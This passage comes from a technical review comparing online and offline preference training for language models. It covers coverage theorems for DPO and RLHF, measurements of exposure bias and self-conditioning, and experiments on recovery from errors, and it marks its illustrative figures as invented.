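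Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which online correction works much better than offline learning. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right second action is simple. An offline learner has to copy the pattern, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to its complexity. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it at the second, so the number of episodes it needs does not depend on the pattern's complexity. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but many writing tasks also involve mistakes that are hard to avoid and easy to fix. In a related construction, adding a score for every alternative action to the offline demonstrations does not help, although the same scores do help when the learner collects its own states.

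### Coverage of whole responses

Preference pairs usually come from the reference policy or another model, not from an expert. Song and colleagues therefore state their theorems in terms of coverage, in a strong form and a weak one. Global coverage, the strong form, holds with constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

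"Every policy" includes one that always writes the response the reference policy is least likely to write, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least one divided by that response's probability. If the reference policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.1, the whole response has probability $10^{-100}$, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{100}$. A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage formally holds, but with a constant far too large to be useful.

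Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies within some reverse KL distance of the reference policy. Its constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

DPO's log-ratio $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, once we subtract a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of that reward over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the best achievable value of the KL-penalized reward by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The factor $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ appears because the trained policy may write a response up to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as often as the reference policy, so an error on that response can count up to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as much. If $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.1$, the bound is on the order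 of 0.2 when $C_{\mathrm{glo}} = 2$, but it is too large to be useful when $C_{\mathrm{glo}} = 10^{100}$.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can fail when global coverage does not hold, using an example with three responses and no prompt. The reference policy writes only $y_1$ and $y_2$ and never $y_3$. The best policy $\pi^*$ for the KL-penalized objective therefore gives $y_3$ zero probability too. Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for both covered responses. Solving for the probabilities gives

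$$\pi(y_1) = \pi^*(y_1)\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}, \qquad \pi(y_2) = \pi^*(y_2)\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

The probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ under $\pi^*$ add up to 1, so the rest must go to the uncovered response:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

A reward error of 0.1 moves about 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$ at $\beta = 1$ and about 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. The reverse KL is infinite in both cases because $y_3$ has zero probability under the reference policy.

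The example is a favorable case for DPO because both log-ratios are wrong by the same amount, so the difference between them is exactly right. The DPO loss depends only on that difference, so a leak of any size would give the same loss. Song and colleagues limit the leak by assuming that the implicit reward is nearly correct in absolute terms, which comparisons alone cannot ensure. IPO has the same weakness because its loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

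A real reference policy would give $y_3$ a tiny probability instead of zero, but a small error on the data could still come with a large drift. Suppose that probability is one in a million, $\beta$ is 1 and the true rewards are all close to zero. With the 9.5% leak, the implicit reward for $y_3$ is wrong by more than 11, but $y_3$ has so little weight in the average that the mean squared error rises only from 0.0100 to about 0.0101. The reverse KL is then about 1 instead of infinite.

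This proves that a policy with a small error on the data can behave badly elsewhere, but it does not prove that gradient descent would find such a policy. In Song and colleagues' simulation with shared features, training instead raised the probability of the best response not covered by the data.

### What a bounded reward model changes

The theorem for RLHF needs only local coverage, provided the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy then stays within a reverse KL distance of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy. Its shortfall is at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average squared error and $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the local coverage constant for that distance. In the three-response example, the RLHF policy would never generate $y_3$, because RLHF multiplies each response's reference probability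 by a finite factor and $y_3$ has a reference probability of zero.

The separation between the methods comes mostly from the limit on the reward. Song and colleagues point out that if the learned reward for $y_3$ could grow without bound, their example would make RLHF fail as well. They consider the limit realistic for RLHF because developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, but DPO has no separate score to clip.

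The protection also depends on $\beta$. The formula for the optimal policy implies that RLHF can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 7.4, so a one-in-a-million response stays rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 485 million, and a bad enough reward error could give $y_3$ almost all the probability. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL still allows exponentially large ratios. Their hybrid method, HyPO, gives DPO a similar guarantee by adding a term that measures the reverse KL on fresh samples.

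Like the simulations, these results all treat a whole response as one action, so they concern uncovered responses and apply to prefixes only indirectly. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if the reference policy rarely reaches a prefix, every response that begins with that prefix is rare too. But the theorems do not separate the chance of writing 514 from what the policy writes afterwards, so they cannot show whether offline training teaches the policy to recover from an error.

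### When online and offline training share their optima

Starting from prefixes and tokens, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) show in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, two-stage RLHF and direct offline training have the same optima, whatever the coverage or the amount of data. This seems to contradict the coverage theorems.

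The proof is short for the case without a reference policy. Offline training fits a policy whose log-probability for a whole response serves as the reward, $r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. If the reward model comes from the same class, fitting it to the same comparisons gives the same $r$. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward plus an entropy bonus, which favors varied output. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which is $\pi(y \mid x)$ again, so reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation to reach the policy that offline training had already found. The version with a reference policy also assumes that the best DPO solution among all possible policies lies within the policy class.

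The equivalence does not refute Song and colleagues, because their separation violates the matching condition by bounding the rewards that RLHF can learn while leaving DPO's implicit rewards unbounded. The equivalence also concerns the set of best solutions. In the three-response example, many policies tie for the lowest loss, so two training methods can share the same best solutions and still produce different policies.

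The theorem shows that online training can correct the error only if the reward model judges responses after 514 better than the policy writes them. If the reward model is as wrong about that text as the policy is, the policy will not learn to recover, however many times it visits that prefix. Advocates of online training tend to overlook this requirement.

In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, online training beat offline training even with the same starting checkpoint and data, so at least one of the theorem's idealized assumptions must fail in practice. They suggest that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one, and that networks learn simple functions from less data. If so, the two-stage method has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In their maze example, a model can learn the reward by seeing that paths which reach the goal without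 crossing a wall beat all others. To learn the best policy directly, it needs data that show which direction to take from every cell, including cells off the usual path, which correspond to the prefixes missing from a preference dataset.

They accept coverage as a contributing factor in the gap, but not as a full explanation. They note that SimPO, an offline method with no explicit pull towards a reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. Adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO also doesn't bring it level with full online training.

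### No new human judgements

A simpler objection comes from information theory. In standard RLHF, the only human judgements are the fixed comparisons that DPO also uses, and by the data processing inequality, processing them cannot add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues add that, given the reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling from the current policy.

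All of this is correct, but it concerns the total amount of information, while the strong reading concerns where training applies it. The comparisons might contain enough information to show that a wrong product should be corrected. A reward model that has learned this can penalize the answer 564 when it appears in a rollout, whereas the DPO loss has no term at that prefix. Sampling also shows which prefixes the policy currently reaches. The inequality does not rule this out, because it is information about the policy rather than about human preferences. Computing the optimum without samples is infeasible for any real model because there are too many possible prefixes.

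The objection also doesn't apply when the labels come from a new source, such as a program that checks whether the answer is 554, a person who rates the model's current outputs, or a judge model with knowledge that the original labellers lacked. Each supplies information that may be missing from the original comparisons. How much online training can add therefore depends heavily on who or what judges the new samples.

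### Recovery when the text cannot be erased

The usual argument for online training, which goes back to DAgger, is that learners need to see their own mistakes to learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt, at least at first sight, that this applies to language models without some means of backtracking. Such a model can only append tokens, so once 514 is in the prefix, no continuation can return to the token sequence of the preferred answer.

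But the linear bound of Ross and colleagues depends on $u$, the extra cost after a mistake if a competent expert takes over, and does not require a return to the same states. Suppose the only cost is 1 for a wrong final answer. An expert who takes over after "168 × 3 = 514" can write "that should be 504" and reach the correct answer, 554, so $u$ is close to zero. If experts failed to repair 5% of such slips, $u$ would be 0.05. A model that disagreed with the expert at 1% of its own prefixes over 100 steps would then have a failure rate at most 5 percentage points above the expert's. Without any recovery, 63% of its responses would contain at least one disagreement, assuming independent errors.

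So the objection depends on whether the judge scores the whole text or only the final answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and a judge who scores only the answer doesn't penalize a false start. These models meet the condition whenever they have room left to revise. When the whole text is the product, as in a translation or a two-word summary, a correction added at the end cannot fully make up for the mistake, and $u$ is larger.

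Agents that run commands also change things outside the text, and whether they can undo a mistake there depends on the action. An agent can restore a file from version control or rerun a failed test. The record of the mistake stays in its prefix, but the state of the task is as good as before. The agent cannot unsend an email or restore data that it deleted without a backup. For those actions, $u$ is the full cost of the failure, and only training that makes the mistake rarer will help.

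The parameter $u$ describes what an expert could achieve from a bad prefix, which may differ from what the model does there. The model's behavior is reflected in $\epsilon$, which has to be measured on the model's own rollouts.

Sampling from the policy is useful even when mistakes can't be undone, which the objection overlooks. A harmless change of wording leads to a prefix that is missing from the data, and the model can make its first serious mistake there. The model can learn to avoid that mistake without learning to backtrack, but it must learn to continue well from a prefix it generated itself.

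### Pessimism about uncovered responses

Another way to deal with poor coverage is what reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. The learner lowers its estimate of a response's reward when the data provide little evidence for it, to keep the policy from favoring responses whose rewards were overestimated by chance. With explicit pessimism, the data need to cover only the responses of the policy the learner hopes to match, not those of every possible policy. Song and colleagues credit this result to Zhan and colleagues (2023), whose algorithm is too demanding to run on language models. Song and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot achieve as much, because a KL penalty is too weak to produce pessimism.

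The weakness is easy to see in numbers. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The policy that assigns 9.5% of its probability to a one-in-a-million response has a reverse KL of about 1 but a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence would therefore effectively rule out such a policy. Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared preference optimization, which builds on this divergence, in 2024. Swamy and colleagues list it among several offline methods that use pessimism to make up for weak regularization.

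Pessimism can stop offline training from making uncovered behaviour worse, which matters because likelihood displacement can be severe. It helps much less with recovery. After the policy writes 514, pessimism favours staying close to what the reference policy would write next. If the reference policy usually carries the mistake forward, the pessimistic policy probably will too. The guarantee compares it with policies that the data cover, and a dataset with hardly any recoveries doesn't cover a policy that recovers.

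### Fresh labels from an improving policy

The most recent of these theorems applies when the source of the data changes during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares ordinary DPO with a version that samples and labels a new batch of pairs from the current policy in each round. Training on the first batch moves the policy closer to the target. Every policy this close covers the target's responses better than the starting policy did, so the next batch is more informative and the next update more accurate.

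An extreme case shows why the starting policy can be a poor source of comparison pairs. Suppose there are ten responses, and the target policy generates each of them about equally often. The starting policy gives one response a score 10 higher than the rest, so it generates that response 99.96% of the time. When it samples two responses, the two differ in only about 8 of every 10,000 pairs. The remaining pairs compare a response with itself and provide no training signal. After an update brings the policy close to the target, about 90% of pairs contain two different responses.

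Let $C$ be the coverage constant for the starting policy and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, any offline learner needs a number of preference pairs proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. On-policy DPO needs a number proportional to $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided each batch is large enough. When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these expressions equal $10{,}000C$ and about $4.6C$. They omit constant factors, but most such factors would not cancel so large a difference.

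The offline lower bound applies to every method that uses only those pairs, including RLHF with a reward model trained on them, however many samples the policy generates. In that respect the theorem is consistent with the information argument of Swamy and colleagues, because the advantage of on-policy training here comes from collecting new labels where they are useful. The proof assumes that these labels follow the true preference probabilities exactly. The paper warns that repeated training on the judgements of one AI annotator can lead to overfitting.

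If the features of the responses are known in advance, a sampler designed before training can choose comparisons that cover every direction in the feature space. With such a sampler, DPO converges in two rounds, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target. For language models, nobody has a list of features that would show in advance which prefixes matter, so this is more an idea for dataset design than a method ready to use.

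Like the theorems of Song and colleagues, this analysis treats each response as one action. It also assumes that the policy's scores are linear in fixed features. Online learning still faces the coverage problem at the start. According to earlier lower bounds that the paper summarizes, if the starting policy almost never writes the best response, both online and offline learners may need about $C$ samples to see it even once. On-policy sampling will bring a model back to the prefix with 514 as often as it makes that slip. But if all its continuations from there end in 564, a judge who compares them has no correction to prefer.

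## Measurements of errors that arise on the model's own output

Researchers can check whether a model does worse on its own text, without further training, by giving it prefixes from its own rollouts and from curated text and comparing what it writes next. If the difference is large, the prefixes missing from a preference dataset matter in practice. The weak reading can still be true if the difference is tiny, but it would then have little effect on performance.

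### The dispute over exposure bias

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that the mismatch now called exposure bias can make errors accumulate quickly. They began training on prefixes of real tokens and gradually replaced most of those tokens with ones the model generated. This improved results on several tasks, including image captioning, but the improvement does not measure how much harm the mismatch had done.

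He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the harm directly. They let a model continue prefixes of equal length, some from real text and some from its own samples, and computed

$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\text{average next-token error after } l \text{ tokens of the model's own text}}{\text{average next-token error after } l \text{ tokens of real text}}$$

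He and colleagues measured a model's error as the distance between its next-token probabilities and the true ones. The true probabilities are unknown for human writing, so they trained a small model on text generated by a larger one and treated the larger model's text and probabilities as the real ones. They then divided the small model's error after its own prefixes by its error after real prefixes. For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not grow with length. It rose to almost 1.9 when the model was instead given real prefixes with their words shuffled. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, human raters scored the quality of a model's continuations at 3.61 out of 5 after real 60-token prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own.

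The damage from a shuffled prefix also faded as the model generated more text, an effect He and colleagues call self-recovery. This recovery is weak, because an encyclopedia article has no final answer and a model can return to fluent prose without correcting an earlier falsehood. They also note that a model that ignored all preceding words would easily pass their test.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts to a length of up to 512 tokens, and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the correct probabilities. They measured how much more error the model made than it would have if its error rate had stayed the same as on real text. The excess was 39% with ordinary sampling, 61% when the model always took the most probable token, and 70% with beam search,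 which tracks several candidate texts at once.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic. The curve has a similar shape to the worst-case bound from imitation learning, but the error is far smaller. An excess of 61% over 500 tokens means 1.61 times the error of a model with no accumulation, whereas under the bound it could be 500 times.

The results disagree partly because the two groups used different measures. Arora and colleagues summed a log-ratio, which has no maximum, over much longer texts, while He and colleagues used short prefixes and distances that have a maximum value. The fine-tuned GPT-2 may also score strange text poorly because it rarely saw such text in training. Both groups studied models with no preference training, so neither result gives a figure for current chat models.

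### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its value to a running total. All but the smallest models completed the first turn almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce a mistake in about half of runs by that point.

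To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the text. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Size did not protect against the planted errors, and those three models also got worse as the share rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation, a history full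 of mistakes leads them to make more.

The experiment shows that errors make new errors more likely, but it doesn't measure whether the model repairs old ones. A turn counts as correct if the model changes the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total is wrongly given as 514, a model that adds 50 and reports 564 is scored as correct. The planted errors are also artificial, and the model's own errors may be more plausible to it.

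The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models used thinking mode to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. One possible reason is that Qwen3's thinking mode was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh.

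The reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers, which somewhat supports the second explanation. If so, the models avoided the bad prefix and did not have to recover from it. Deleting old turns from the history also helped models without thinking. Instructing models to recheck their previous total helped less. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes when recalculating.

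Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct in these benchmarks is subjective.

### Early guesses in conversation

People often leave out details in conversation and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and gives his speed, his target and the rate at which snowballs melt only in later turns.

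Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when models received the instruction in pieces, one after another, than when they received it all at once. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their whole-instruction score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models tended to give full answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when the missing facts arrived.

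This comparison changes more than the model's own text, because the model also receives the facts later. Laban and colleagues ran a narrower test in which the last message repeated every detail. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this test, compared with 90.9 when given only the bulleted list, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. The final message was complete in both conditions, so the remaining losses of 14 and 18 points come from the conversation before it. That conversation includes the model's guesses, but also extra length and the user's piecemeal messages.

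The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the other models, keeping only 64% and 61% of their single-message scores. A difference in tasks may explain the apparent contradiction with Sinha and colleagues' result. Every request in the running sum is complete, and the model can safely ignore its old answers. Laban and colleagues' conversations begin with incomplete requests, and the reasoning models' replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

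Later studies found similar losses in other settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports them for questions that require combining several facts, even when the model can look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, the second question differs from the first and may be harder.

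Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, came closest to isolating the model's own contribution. They took finished conversations of the kind Laban and colleagues studied, kept every user message, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 conversations with five models. Padding the placeholder to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so shorter text does not explain the gain.

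Removing the five models' own replies restored only about a seventh of the 0.186 they had lost on average when the instructions arrived in pieces. But it also removed useful text along with harmful text. Among conversations scored as right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve writing commands for other software and fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because an early draft of a program is worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its own replies.

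Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure slightly overstates the method's success, since each conversation allowed about six attempts. When they repeated the replacements behind 60 of the largest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs, even with randomness set to its minimum. They also kept the user messages fixed, although a real user might have reacted differently to different replies.

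In everyday conversations the model's own replies may matter less. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing them with one-sentence summaries often left quality unchanged, partly because 36.4% of user messages made sense on their own. But it also describes cases where a reasoning error or an invented fact spread from one reply to the next.

### Agents and long reasoning traces

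*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for each step of agent runs in software engineering and computer use. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

In these runs, a step was more than ten times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. This doesn't establish that one error causes the next, because the runs were only observed, with no swapped prefixes, and hard tasks produce clusters of errors anyway. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of tasks are easy, with a 1% error rate at each step, that 5% are hard, with a 50% error rate, and that earlier errors have no influence on later ones. A step is then wrong 2.3% of the time after a correct step and 36.5%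 of the time after a wrong one. Real tasks probably differ less in difficulty than this, and earlier errors probably do cause some later ones, but the observed ratio alone cannot separate the effect of earlier errors from that of task difficulty.

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it solves the task after its first mistake. Agents recovered in 30.5% of runs overall, but the rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Software agents overlooked their mistakes more often, but failing tests and error messages revealed many of them. Their recovery therefore depended heavily on text that the environment added to the prefix.

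*ReflectPO* (2026) reports less recovery for the smaller model Qwen3-8B. The model made errors in 79% of its runs on one agent benchmark and 96% on another, and later repaired only 19% of its wrong steps. These counts call for caution because an AI judge produced them. When Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, each found the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs.

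Having a model continue a failed reasoning trace from different points can show where the solution becomes hard to save. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B continued its own failed solutions to competition mathematics problems from ten evenly spaced points, 16 times from each. In the plotted examples, it often succeeded from early points, then the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. This looks more like commitment to one wrong idea than a slow build-up of small errors. However, these solutions were chosen because they failed, so some decline is inevitable. A proper comparison would also have the model continue successful solutions to the same problems from the same depths.

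### A prefix-swap test

None of these experiments provides the exact measurement required for the strong reading, but a reader with a model and a few hundred problems could approximate it.

1. Choose problems whose steps a grader can check, each with a curated solution from the same source as the preference data but held out of training.
2. Sample one rollout per problem, and cut it and the curated solution after the same number of steps. If either has already finished, drop the problem.
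3. Have the model write the next step from each prefix. Ask a grader who doesn't know where the prefix came from whether the step is a good one. Building on an earlier mistake without correcting it counts as an error.
4. Compare the two error rates on the same problems, and report separately the rollouts that already contain a mistake.

It helps to leave out problems that the model always or never solves. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measures recovery on only the 131 questions for which every model compared gave at least one right and one wrong answer.

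The following numbers are invented. They assume 200 problems and include a second model of similar ability that continues the same prefixes.

| Prefix (invented data) | Share of the model's rollouts | Model's next-step error | Second model's next-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | – | 4% | 4% |
| Own, no mistake so far | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Own, with a mistake | 20% | 60% | 35% |
| Own, all | 100% | 16% | 11% |

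The model does four times as badly on its own prefixes as on curated ones. Almost all the difference comes from the 40 prefixes that contain a mistake, since harmless differences in wording make it only one percentage point worse.

Those 40 prefixes come disproportionately from hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 1% error rate after curated prefixes, and half are hard, with a 7% rate. If 5 of the mistaken prefixes come from easy problems and 35 from hard ones, their baseline, adjusted for difficulty, is 6.25% instead of 4%. Difficulty explains little of the 60% in this example, though it could explain much more in real data.

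The sample is also small. With only forty prefixes, the 95% margin of error around the 60% is about 15 percentage points, and sampling more continuations from the same prefixes would not shrink it much. For a model that seldom makes mistakes, a serious test would need thousands of problems.

A further condition tests whether it matters who wrote the mistake. The tester changes 504 to 514 in the curated solution and lets the model continue. If the model does as badly there as after its own 514, the problem is continuing from a wrong number, regardless of its source. If it does better, its own prefixes have some other fault, such as a confused plan that led to the error.

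### When a prefix is hard for any model

In the invented table, the second model also fails 35% of the time after a mistake it didn't make, so some of the difficulty comes from the text itself. *SCOPE* (2026) gives real evidence of this. A 7-billion-parameter teacher model took over incorrect solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter student and tried to reach the right answer. It succeeded more often when it found the student's text easy to predict, with a gap of up to 19.4% between the most and least predictable groups. A garbled argument can mislead a model that didn't write it, and no choice of training data will make every such argument easy to correct.

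Even a large gap between a model and its peers would not show which training method caused it, because the commercial models in these studies went through several kinds of training that their developers describe only in part. The Qwen3 results with thinking switched on and off come closer to comparing training methods, but the models also write more before they answer when thinking is on.

The test would be more informative if the tester saved the original prefixes and ran it before and after offline preference training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training cuts the share of rollouts with a mistake from 20% to 10% and changes nothing else. The model still fails 60% of the time on the 40 saved prefixes, so it has not become better at recovering from mistakes. Its error rate on its own prefixes still falls from 16% to 10.5%, because fewer of them contain a mistake. To learn whether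 the lack of improvement in recovery is a limit of offline training, the tester would also need a second copy of the model, trained online with the same preference labels.

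## Online and offline training compared with the same labels

Since 2024, several groups have trained two copies of a model with the same starting weights and preference labels, letting only one copy learn from its own samples. Most of these groups scored whole responses, so their results are only indirect evidence about recovery from mistakes.

Some early comparisons changed the loss as well as the source of the text. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an online reinforcement learning method. They argued that offline training poses a harder optimization problem, but the different losses make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from sampling. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argued that online methods are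 better at finding the responses with the highest learned reward if these lie outside the preference data. If the data already contained such responses, online training had no clear advantage.

### One loss, two sources of text

Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They trained an 11-billion-parameter judge on human preferences for four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. They then relabelled every pair with the judge and from then on treated its judgements as the truth. The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs, using the IPO loss.

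For the online run, they trained a second judge on the same pairs, with 770 million parameters. The policy wrote two responses to a prompt, the small judge picked the better one, and the same IPO loss updated the policy. Everything the online policy learned about preferences came from this judge, which was smaller and less accurate than the first. They used the large judge again only to score the trained policies on 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed opponent.

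Tang and colleagues also tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs, but used one setting for all the online runs. Online training still reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for chat and harmlessness. In both kinds of run, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, because both optimized an imperfect stand-in for the large judge.

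### Replaying the online run in the wrong order

One obvious explanation is that the online policy learns from a wider range of text. It writes 32 pairs in each of 4,000 training steps, or 128,000 in total, and these include the mistakes typical of every stage of its training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all of the pairs with their labels and used them as a fixed dataset to train a new copy of the starting model.

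Training on the saved data in its original order should reproduce the online run exactly, because each update depends only on the current weights and the current batch. It did, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same kind of hardware. The batches were then shuffled, so the new policy had the same prompts, responses and labels in a different order. With a full shuffle, the average batch arrived about 1,300 steps earlier or later than the step at which the online policy generated it.

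After a full shuffle, the new policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline pairs, except on chat, where its results were much closer to those of the online run. Light shuffling left quality about the same, and quality dropped markedly only when the batches were well mixed.

This is strong evidence that coverage does not fully explain the gap. If ordinary offline training fell short only because its dataset lacked the right responses, adding them should have closed the gap regardless of their order.

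However, the saved data cover the online policy's text, and the new policy soon stops resembling the online policy. Suppose that by step 1,000 the online policy had stopped writing 514 in the pens problem and started leaving out the delivery charge instead. Its batches from that period would correct the new mistake. A policy that trains on shuffled batches may see those corrections at step 50, long before it makes that mistake, and may develop a different mistake that the online policy never made. Tang and colleagues compare their result to earlier work in which one reinforcement learning agent learned passively from another agent's experience. The test shows that another policy's prefixes are a poor substitute for the policy's own, even when both policies started from the same weights, so missing prefixes could still be a cause.

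It is less clear why the order matters so much. For a lookup table with one parameter per response, the IPO loss is a sum of squares whose minimum does not depend on the order, so enough training would erase the difference. In a network, each update also changes the model's behaviour on other text, so a correction can fade or do damage before the policy generates the text it applies to.

Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair, which amounts to SFT on the winners. Online training was still better on every task they tested except chat, but training on the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. The timing of the data therefore seems to matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of rejected responses.

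Likelihood displacement is a plausible explanation. Lowering the probability of a response that the policy no longer generates does little direct good but can still cause displacement, and without fresh samples, later batches do not reveal the damage. The probability of the preferred responses in the original dataset fell in all the IPO runs, and it fell most in the offline runs. This fits the explanation, though Tang and colleagues did not test it directly.

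Model size also matters. When the experiments were repeated with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between the online run and the shuffled data shrank considerably on two of three tasks as the policy grew. The gap between online training and ordinary offline data shrank more slowly and may level off. The order of the data may therefore matter less in larger models, and its content more. Even the largest of these policies is small by current standards, so the shuffling result may not hold for today's models.

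### Good at ranking, worse at writing

Offline training still performed poorly with higher-quality responses. Tang and colleagues used the finished online policy to generate both responses in every pair, and the large judge labelled them. Training on these pairs raised the offline policy only slightly above the starting model. Pairs with one response from an early version of the online policy and one from the finished version offered more contrast but worked no better.

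This result also conflicts with the theory behind IPO, which predicts that the trained policy will improve on the policy that generated the data. Here it ended up far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that any response could appear in the data. Text from a much better policy rarely contains the prefixes that the starting model produces, so critics of offline training would also expect this result.

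A trained policy can also rank responses by its implicit reward. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy correlated only weakly with response quality. A developer therefore learns very little about the model's rollouts from a falling preference loss and rising ranking accuracy.

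None of the policies, including the online ones, could rank its own responses significantly better than chance. Online training could still improve the policy because a separate judge ranked its responses.

### One batch of fresh samples

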